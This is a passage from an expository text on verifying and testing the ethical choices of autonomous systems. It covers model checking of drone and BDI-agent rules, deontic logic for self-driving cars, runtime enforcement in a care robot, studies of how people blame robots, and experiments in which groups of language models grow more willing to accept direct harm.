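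Fairness conditions, which make the checker ignore unrealistic runs, can also make a result misleading. The drone model has two, which restrict the search to runs in which each of the first team's drones keeps returning to the state of moving towards its task. They are meant to exclude runs in which a drone delays forever. But unless the model puts crashed drones back to work, they also exclude every run in which one of these drones crashes permanently, including the runs that the ethical formulas were written for. Engineers should check whether the model returns crashed drones to work before they trust a result about crashes.

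### What a successful check proves

A result of "true" from MCMAS means that the formula holds on every run of the model that starts from a listed initial state and meets the fairness conditions. The result depends on several assumptions the checker cannot test.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The finished software behaves like the model | A programmer forgets the battery exception |
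| The listed situations are complete | Two emergencies happen together, and the model has no state for that |
| The utilities and principles are right | A low score for animals is a mistake |
| People choose only from the actions listed | The silver commander does not answer |
| One step is short enough | "At the next step" turns out to mean a minute later |
| Every action is visible to every agent at once | A radio link is slow or broken |

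Abeywickrama and Ramchurn ask how realistic the last assumption is and answer that they use it only to coordinate agents. But coordination is where the assumption matters. For example, the rule on manual control works because the commander's side of the model responds to the drone's emergency action in the same step.

The assumption is hardest to accept when a drone loses contact. The formula requires the silver commander to react at the next step, as if the commander could observe the loss of contact directly, but a real commander can only infer it from missing messages. If a drone flying at 15 metres a second reports every 10 seconds, and the commander waits for three missed reports, it covers 450 metres before anyone reacts.

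An engineer can remove the assumption by modelling the radio as another agent, which passes on, delays or loses each message. The commander's evolution function would then depend on the radio's actions instead of the drone's. The formula with AX would fail, and the team would have to decide how many steps of delay it can accept. The model would have more states, but its results would apply to a team that can lose contact.

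### Checking the agent's own program

The first assumption in the table is unnecessary if the checker works on the program that the agent will run. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) takes this approach with the uncrewed aircraft from the earlier emergency landing example. The aircraft's decisions come from a BDI agent, a program written in terms of its beliefs, its goals (called desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions).

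Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe how the system, called ETHAN, makes a choice.

1. In normal circumstances, the agent follows its ordinary plans. The designers assume that earlier testing or verification has shown these to be ethical.
2. In an emergency that these plans don't cover, a separate planner proposes new ones. It labels each with the ethical principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people".
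3. The agent ranks the proposals by an ethical policy for that context.
4. It carries out the highest-ranked plan.

The principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or to let it become false. A policy is a finite set of these principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate them. Any two principles must be comparable, although they may tie. The agent compares plans using this policy, so it doesn't need utilities.

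The main result is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If it carries out a plan that violates a principle, no better plan was available. The drone formulas lack this requirement, which connects the ranking to the agent's choice.

The checker, AJPF, runs the agent's program with every combination of information the agent might receive. Dennis and Fisher describe its use on a robot that can step between a person and a danger, and that ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's laws. For each law and each pair of tasks, AJPF tried the cases where the first task is better, the second is better, and the two are equal. Dennis and Fisher verified that if the robot chose a task that broke the third law, on protecting itself, every other task broke the first or second law.

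With three tasks there are three pairs, so one law gives 27 patterns of answers. Only 13 of these are consistent rankings, and the rest include circles in which each task is better than the next. The checker can test all 27 patterns without weakening the proof, since a property that holds for all of them also holds for the 13, though at worst it may report a fault that could never occur.

According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), tools such as MCMAS are more general and not specifically designed for BDI agents. Because AJPF works closely with the program, it examines states individually, so a space of 10³⁸ states is far too large for it. The published checks of ethical choice are correspondingly small, with two or three tasks or four landing sites, and they cover one agent rather than a team. Designers could use both tools, with MCMAS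 checking who may give which orders and AJPF checking how each drone chooses once it has authority.

### Ethics that change with the context

A ranking that suits one situation may not suit another. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to a smart home whose values change during the day. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and a set of changes to a default model. For example, being able to see has a utility of 10 by default and 0 at night, when people are asleep. Whenever the house updates its beliefs, it returns to the default model and applies the changes for every context that now holds. Two contexts that can occur together must not assign different utilities to the same thing.

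They proved one safety property for two versions of the house, a utilitarian one and a Kantian one:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "at some point", B means that the agent believes something, and D means that it has attempted an action. If the house ever believes there is a fire, it will at some point try to evacuate people, whatever sequence of contexts comes before or after.

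The check is most useful when residents can edit the values. For example, a resident who hates being disturbed might give waking up at night a utility of −60. People's safety has a utility of 50, so an evacuation that wakes the resident scores −10 and the utilitarian house does not raise the alarm. The checker would reveal this before a real fire by returning a run with a fire at night, and the resident could see which change had caused the failure. Checking the same property would also reveal the fault in the earlier house that refused to evacuate because the lights used electricity.

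The proof for the Kantian house depends on a utilitarian program as well as the Kantian principle. The principle only rules actions out. In an example without a fire, the house turns on a games console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent wraps their presents, because the children benefit from the parent's goal, but it will not do so to let the parent watch television. On a quiet evening, the principle would permit evacuating the house as well as turning on the lights, so the utilitarian program chooses among the actions that remain. In a fire, that program picks evacuation from the permitted actions, so the result still relies on someone having set the utilities correctly.

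The formula is also weaker than it may seem to a resident. A house with a broken smoke detector never believes there is a fire, so it satisfies the formula even if it does nothing. A house that waits an hour before acting also satisfies it, because ◇ sets no deadline. D records only an attempt, so the formula would hold even if the doors were jammed.

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth checking into two kinds. Some establish that a program applies its ethical theory correctly, for example, that it always chooses the least bad plan. Others test whether the theory and values are right, using a scenario where people agree on the answer. The fire property belongs to the second kind. Both kinds are necessary because a program can apply a bad ranking perfectly, or give the right answer in a test for the wrong reason.

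### What a car ought to do

None of the formulas so far can express an obligation. AG p means that p will always be true, whereas an agent can fail to fulfil a duty. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) explains why "always" can't replace "ought". If p is always true, it is true now, but a car that ought to brake may not be braking. Engineers also need to ask what a car should do after breaking a rule. If "ought" meant "always", a broken duty would be a contradiction, and any answer to that question would follow from it.

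They use a logic by the philosopher John Horty that separates what a car will do, can do, sees to and ought to do. The logic represents time as a tree whose branches are possible futures. An action is the set of futures that remain possible after the car takes it. The car sees to it that p if p is true in all of those futures, so that nothing the other drivers do can prevent it. A stricter version, deliberately seeing to it, also requires that p was not already inevitable.

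To define obligations, the designer gives each future a value. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in some case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The car ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

Suppose a car is following a lorry. The values below are illustrative.

| Action | The lorry keeps going | The lorry brakes hard |
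|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 6 | 6 |
| Close the gap | 6 | −10, because they collide |

Keeping a safe distance dominates closing the gap, so it is the only optimal action. Because it guarantees no collision, the car has an obligation to avoid one.

However, a small change in the values can remove the obligation. If closing the gap saves a little time, the designer might raise the value of that action to 7 for the case where the lorry keeps going. Neither action then dominates the other, so both are optimal. Because closing the gap doesn't guarantee safety, the obligation to avoid a collision disappears. One point of saved time removes an obligation worth 16 points, because the definition depends on neither the size of the loss nor its probability. Designers who use this logic should test their obligations against small changes in the values.

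Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. They translate the first rule, which forbids hitting another car from behind, in two ways. One translation requires the car to see to it that there is no collision, and this duty lapses once a collision is inevitable. The other requires the car to see to it that it does not deliberately cause a collision. This duty still applies when a collision is inevitable, but the car then fulfils it trivially. Neither translation therefore lets a team record a violation once the car can no longer avoid the crash.

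Another rule is that right of way is given, not taken. Formally, each car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone else has given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, the first option is impossible, so the logic implies that the car has a duty to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject this as unreasonable and substitute a rule that a car without right of way does not proceed. But that rule is logically equivalent to "the car has right of way or it does not proceed". The sliding car would still have a duty to obtain right of way, so the problem seems to remain.

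They also argue that the Mobileye rules would let a car facilitate an accident between two others, for instance by braking repeatedly until the driver behind brakes too and is hit by a third car. The rules make each car responsible only for its own collisions. In the logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so a car that need not refrain from facilitating the crash is free to facilitate it. The criticism is fair, but the formula is a poor way to express it. Seeing to an accident means guaranteeing it, and a car that brakes repeatedly only makes one more likely, since an alert driver behind could still stop in time.

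A car's obligations also change as it acts. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that a car may have a duty now to see to it that it is in the exit lane at the next moment, but no longer have that duty when the moment arrives. They prove that the duty carries over if the car acts optimally, but after a poor choice, the best remaining future may lead to a different exit. A checker that evaluated each moment separately could therefore find that a car that keeps making bad choices has broken fewer and fewer duties.

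Their paper includes the first model-checking algorithm for this logic, which they tried on a motorway-driving controller from earlier research. The algorithm determines whether a controller has an obligation, given the values it is designed to maximise, but not whether the controller fulfils that obligation. In the first version of the lorry example, the car has a duty to avoid a collision even if a software fault makes it close the gap. The method is best for finding out which obligations follow from a set of rewards, and a separate check has to cover the machine's behaviour.

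### Systems with learned components

All these proofs need an explicit description of how the agent chooses. A neural network that recognises people in video consists of millions of numbers adjusted during training, with no rules to read. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn report that MCMAS cannot verify machine-learning models, although researchers have built early tools for verifying neural networks. Dennis and Fisher thought in 2024 that formal verification of ethics learned purely from data might still be impossible, in which case such systems can only be tested.

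The usual answer is to keep important decisions out of the learned components. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that explicit, rule-based components make a system's executive decisions, so that engineers can verify them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) does this with a BDI agent. AJPF checks the agent's program before the mission, so the check doesn't slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people without mathematical training could compare them with what they asked for. Translating the drone formulas this way would have shown that the manual-control rule leaves out emergencies.

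Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automate the earlier step of building the model. Their prototype generates it from a system's obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, and a model checker then evaluates queries about it. This could reduce the mistakes people make when writing models by hand, but someone still has to classify the actions.

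Separating the components limits what a proof covers. Suppose a drone ranks people above property, but its image recogniser overlooks people in 2 per cent of occupied fields. When the only alternative to an occupied field is a road with power lines, the drone will land among the people in 2 per cent of cases. The proof still holds in those cases, because it shows only that the drone chooses the most ethical plan given its beliefs.

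The team can combine the proof with a measured error rate. If the recogniser is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time and the agent always chooses correctly when the recogniser is right, the agent lands among people in at most 2 per cent of such emergencies. The logic of risk by Gladyshev and colleagues can express such a limit. But the error rate comes from test images and may be much higher in smoke, floodwater or rubble, so, unlike the proof, it needs checking again in each new disaster.

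If a system learns its values and stores them as explicit rules or rankings, existing methods can check those rules, but not whether the system learned the right values from its users. If a network turns images directly into flight commands, the model checker has no ranking or list of plans to examine.

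## Testing the running system and its acceptance by people

A model checker can prove that a drone's design follows its rules, but the finished drone may still behave differently. A team can address this by monitoring the drone as it works and correcting it. The people around the drone may also object to what the rules require, and addressing this requires experiments on how people judge machines that face dilemmas.

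### Enforcing rules during operation

Runtime enforcement means monitoring a system in operation and changing its behaviour when it would break a rule. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, present an enforcer for SLEEC rules called SLEEC@run.time. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. The enforcer is a separate program that works alongside the robot's own software in a repeating loop:

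1. **Monitor.** It collects sensor readings and turns them into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a temperature of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
2. **Analyse.** It finds the rules whose conditions are now true.
3. **Plan.** It works out what those rules require.
4. **Execute.** It translates the requirements into tasks, which the robot's control software carries out in place of whatever it had planned.

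The rules are in a model separate from the robot's code, so staff can upload a revised set while the robot is running. De Sanctis and colleagues describe a process in which each revision goes through the same formal analysis as the original rules before staff upload it.

They divide the robot's situations into three regions. The robot is in the ethics-respectful region when no rule requires anything of it, and in the ethics-critical region when a rule requires an action it can perform. It is in the ethics-disregarding region when the rules don't cover the situation or it fails to comply. The enforcer is meant to bring the robot back from the ethics-critical region to the ethics-respectful one. This classification depends entirely on the rules. If a team wrote a rule that a drone with a failing battery must dive into the crowd, a drone that did so would count as back in the ethics-respectful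 region.

### The care-robot trial

The robot has nine rules. One applies when a patient stops exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

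In interviews, four academics judged the rules generally correct and suggested improvements, such as asking a patient who values privacy before leaving the door open in a warm room. They disagreed about whether withholding a patient's data when the patient has not given consent protects the patient's autonomy or merely follows the law. All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published research on SLEEC methods, so the review shows little about what patients or nurses would think.

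De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, simulating the robot's sensors and actions. The enforcer gave the expected orders every time. An enforcer with an error rate of 0.4 per cent on such tests would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 750, so the true rate is probably lower.

The enforcer added an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds and never more than 104. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel just over a metre in the average delay. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that delay. In further tests with artificial rule sets, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still only about 15 milliseconds for a set comparable to a published one with 39 rules.

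These tests show that the enforcer applies the rules correctly, but they cannot show that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, they cannot show whether the rules lead to the right response when a patient stops exercising because of a hurt knee.

| Repetitions | Has the robot already encouraged the patient? | What the enforcer orders |
|---|---|---|
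| All completed | Yes or no | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Too few | No | Encourage the patient |
| Too few | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

The enforcer uses the nested reading of exceptions, so it checks for the injury only if both earlier exceptions apply. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not treat a lack of motivation as an injury. They say the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. But the enforcer's orders override tasks this software has already planned, so an order to show the next exercise might displace a plan to fetch help.

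Another rule appears to contain an error. As printed, it lets the robot ask permission to keep the door open only if it has already asked. The last condition should presumably be "permission was already asked" instead of "permission was not asked". A test whose expected answers come from the printed rule would not catch this error.

The trial on a real humanoid robot was much smaller and used only the training rule. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so the trial could not test the one-minute rest or another rule's five-minute limit for waking a patient before the robot alerts a nurse. The measured delay also excludes any time a robot may need to finish a movement before it can safely change what it is doing.

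In the main tests, the enforcer ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. A drone set up this way would lose its enforcer when it lost contact, which is also when it would face one of its listed dilemmas. The drone therefore has to carry the enforcer on board, and the team has to measure the delay again on the drone's computer.

### When two rules conflict in operation

SLEEC@run.time is designed to remove conflicts before the robot starts work. Engineers write invariants (statements that must always be true), such as "the robot never has orders to open and close the door at the same time". They then run the model with random inputs to look for violations.

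An invariant catches only conflicts that somebody anticipated. The engineers also automatically check for rules that give one variable two different values, but this check would miss the door conflict because "open the door" and "close the door" are separate variables, and the rules set both to true.

Random inputs can also miss a conflict. If a conflict occurs only when ten yes-or-no conditions have one particular combination of values, each random test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering it, and 750 tests have about a 48 per cent chance of missing it entirely. A satisfiability checker of the kind described earlier searches for such cases systematically.

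If a conflict gets through, the enforcer evaluates all the rules together and passes on every order they produce. De Sanctis and colleagues describe no procedure for choosing between incompatible orders, so the result would depend on the robot's control software. A team should therefore add a priority list, which might rank a call about a fire above a patient's refusal of help after a fall. For conflicts the list does not cover, the robot needs a safe fallback and should alert a person.

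Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that systems negotiate some conflicts while they operate. They borrow philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which covers the fixed demands of law and safety, and soft ethics, which covers the choices the law leaves open. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how much detail it records may depend on the season and the wishes of people nearby. The paper is a research agenda and does not present a working system. Negotiation could help a team plan its next flights, but not respond to an emergency.

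### How people judge robots in dilemmas

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* that they have no strong measure of whether their drones resolve dilemmas well. The engineer who builds the model also judges the result, by inspecting simulations and counterexamples. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn leave user tests to future work, so it is unknown whether commanders would accept the drones' choices.

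Psychologists have studied how people judge machines' decisions by using short written stories in which either a person or a machine faces the same dilemma. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first such comparison, from two online experiments with 316 participants in total. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants considered it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed humans considerably more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost equally for either.

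Three further studies by Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found a stronger contrast, with people blaming robots more for inaction and humans more for action. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that participants in both Japan and the United States put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. A drone that keeps waiting for contact may therefore attract more blame than a human pilot who does the same.

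People do not always want robots to make the utilitarian choice. *Innocence over utilitarianism* tested a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. It also reports the same pattern in a survey of about 19,000 people. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. The earlier experiments may therefore have measured a preference for robots that act as much as a preference for saving the greater number.

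People also reject some actions by machines that they accept from humans. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, although the circumstances and results were identical. This finding counts against the illustrative rules under which a care robot gives a patient critical medicine that the patient has refused.

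Other experiments contradict the early findings more directly. In research by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, covered in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people judged an AI's behaviour in the trolley problem more immoral and more blameworthy than a human's. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference in two studies, in which people blamed whichever agent broke a norm, human or machine. In its third study, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less. A commander could therefore escape some blame because people blame the drone, even if the commander's own conduct was just as bad.

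The case closest to the drone team is the military dilemma in *AI in the Sky*, where an agent must either launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Participants applied the same norms to a human pilot, an AI and an autonomous drone. But *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that they blamed the pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, while they blamed the machines similarly for both. The suggested explanation is that people see the pilot as part of a social structure that can justify some choices, and are less inclined to see machines that way. Only 51 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the drone, so the drone results exclude nearly half of them.

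Appearance and wording also affect the answers. *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* reports that participants blamed a humanoid robot less than a human or an automated system. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments in which a pattern of responses reversed after the researchers removed language about mental states and clarified the question about responsibility.

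Researchers also disagree more about what blame measures than about blame itself. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) cover 36 studies of whether people see machines as moral agents. They note that a direct measure appeared only recently and few studies have used it, so they also rely on indirect signs such as blame. A drone team cannot take a general figure for public acceptance from this research, so it needs to ask its own commanders and local people about its own drones, and check whether rewording the questions changes the answers.

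### Whether causal structure predicts difficulty

A formal model may help a team choose which cases to ask about. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, used causal agency models to distinguish dilemmas in which acting dominates refraining, such as the sinking boat, from those in which it does not, such as the trolley problem. They predicted that people would find the second type harder, and participants' ratings supported this.

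The results were preliminary, but a program could use the same comparison to choose which of the listed dilemmas the team should discuss with people first.

### Language-model agents, alone and in groups

An agent built on a language model has no explicit ranking of outcomes that an engineer can inspect, so experiments are the main way to find out how it responds to dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. The models consistently favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". An engineer should therefore ask both "Should the drone divert?" and "Should the drone stay on course?" If the model answers "no" to both, neither answer reliably predicts what it would do.

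In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion changes such judgements. They gave standard moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, trying to agree, and gave private ratings at the end. The researchers ran each trial three times.

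In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to their death to save five, the groups gave higher ratings than the single models. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by an estimated 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.594 on a logarithmic scale). Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

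All six models shifted in the same direction. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, while for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. Newer models have since replaced all six, so a team would have to repeat the test with the models it uses.

The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. Human groups also become more accepting of harm for the greater good, and one study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models differ from people and from one another. But their text reports that model groups became more impartial, while their table, read as labelled, shows impartiality falling in five of the six models and willingness to cause direct harm rising in five. Reversing the table's signs makes impartiality rise but willingness to harm fall.

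### Requirements for one agent in a group

This shift is a problem for requirements that engineers write and test for one agent. Suppose a planning agent may recommend endangering a bystander in at most 25 per cent of a set of test cases. When tested alone, it does so in 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.25. If discussion multiplied those odds by 1.8, they would rise to 0.45, or about 31 per cent, and the group would fail a test that each agent passes alone.

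Engineers can respond in several ways:

- They can test the agents in every group size and with every discussion format that the team will use.
- They can apply the limit to the group's final decision, and repeat the test whenever someone adds an agent or replaces a model.
- The system can record each agent's verdict before and after discussion, and alert a commander if an action changes from forbidden to permitted.
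- An enforcer outside the discussion can check the agreed action against the written rules, so that agents cannot talk one another out of a prohibition.

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding a dissenting agent but did not test this. They also used identical copies of one model. A real team might combine different models with human commanders, and its discussions could shift judgements by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

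### Whether approval matters

A philosopher could object that none of these surveys bears on what an agent ought to do, since a majority can approve of something wrong. Suppose, for example, that a drone can drop its only life raft to one innocent swimmer or to two people whose drunkenness caused the accident. The rescue experiments suggest that people would think better of the drone if it saved the innocent swimmer. But a drunk person still has a claim to be rescued, and the drone could not reliably establish who was at fault.

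Approval is also easy to influence. For a dissertation, Wolff gave people advice about nine dilemmas that involved sacrificing someone. Advice to follow a moral rule made them more likely to follow it, utilitarian advice had little effect, and an AI's advice was about as persuasive as a person's. Some of the approval measured in a survey could therefore come from how well a robot explains its choices.

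The best reason to test whether people accept an agent's choices is that team members have to work with the agent whether or not those choices are right. If a bronze commander expects a failing drone to head for an empty field and it keeps waiting instead, the commander may send people into danger. Team members also need a way to contest a choice, because they may know something that the engineers missed. Autili and colleagues similarly argue that people's ethical preferences differ and change, so a system should revise how it handles them and be able to explain the outcome to those affected.

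The objection is still correct about whether a rule is right. A drone could be perfectly predictable and follow a terrible rule, and the people it flies over may have no chance to contest anything. Widespread disapproval is a good reason to re-examine a rule, since many people may have noticed a harm that the model omits, but it does not prove the rule wrong. The reply does show that a team should measure how well people can predict the drone's behavior separately from whether they approve of it, because a commander can dislike a rule and still predict exactly what the drone will do.

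### Measures of success

A team could replace the engineer's visual inspection with measures like these.

| Question | Measure | A weaker alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent obey its rules? | Share of required actions that it completes on time, according to an independent camera or observer | The enforcer's log, which records orders and not results |
| Can commanders foresee its choices? | Share of listed dilemmas in which each commander correctly predicts what it will do | A survey of trust, since people may trust a machine they misunderstand |
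| Can people contest its choices? | Share of objections that receive a reasoned answer before the next flight | The number of objections, which may be low because nobody knows how to object |
| Does discussion change its verdicts? | Difference between verdicts given alone and after discussion | Tests of each agent alone |

Foresight is easy to test. An engineer describes ten dilemmas with two options each, and the commander predicts the drone's choices before seeing the simulation. Someone who guesses has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting nine or more right. The drone's choice should be surprising in some of the dilemmas, because otherwise a commander could score well by assuming that the drone always does what a person would.

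A commander may make a wrong prediction because they have not learned the rule, in which case training should help, or because they understand the situation better than the engineers did, in which case the team should change the rule. Asking commanders to explain their predictions helps the team tell which is the case.
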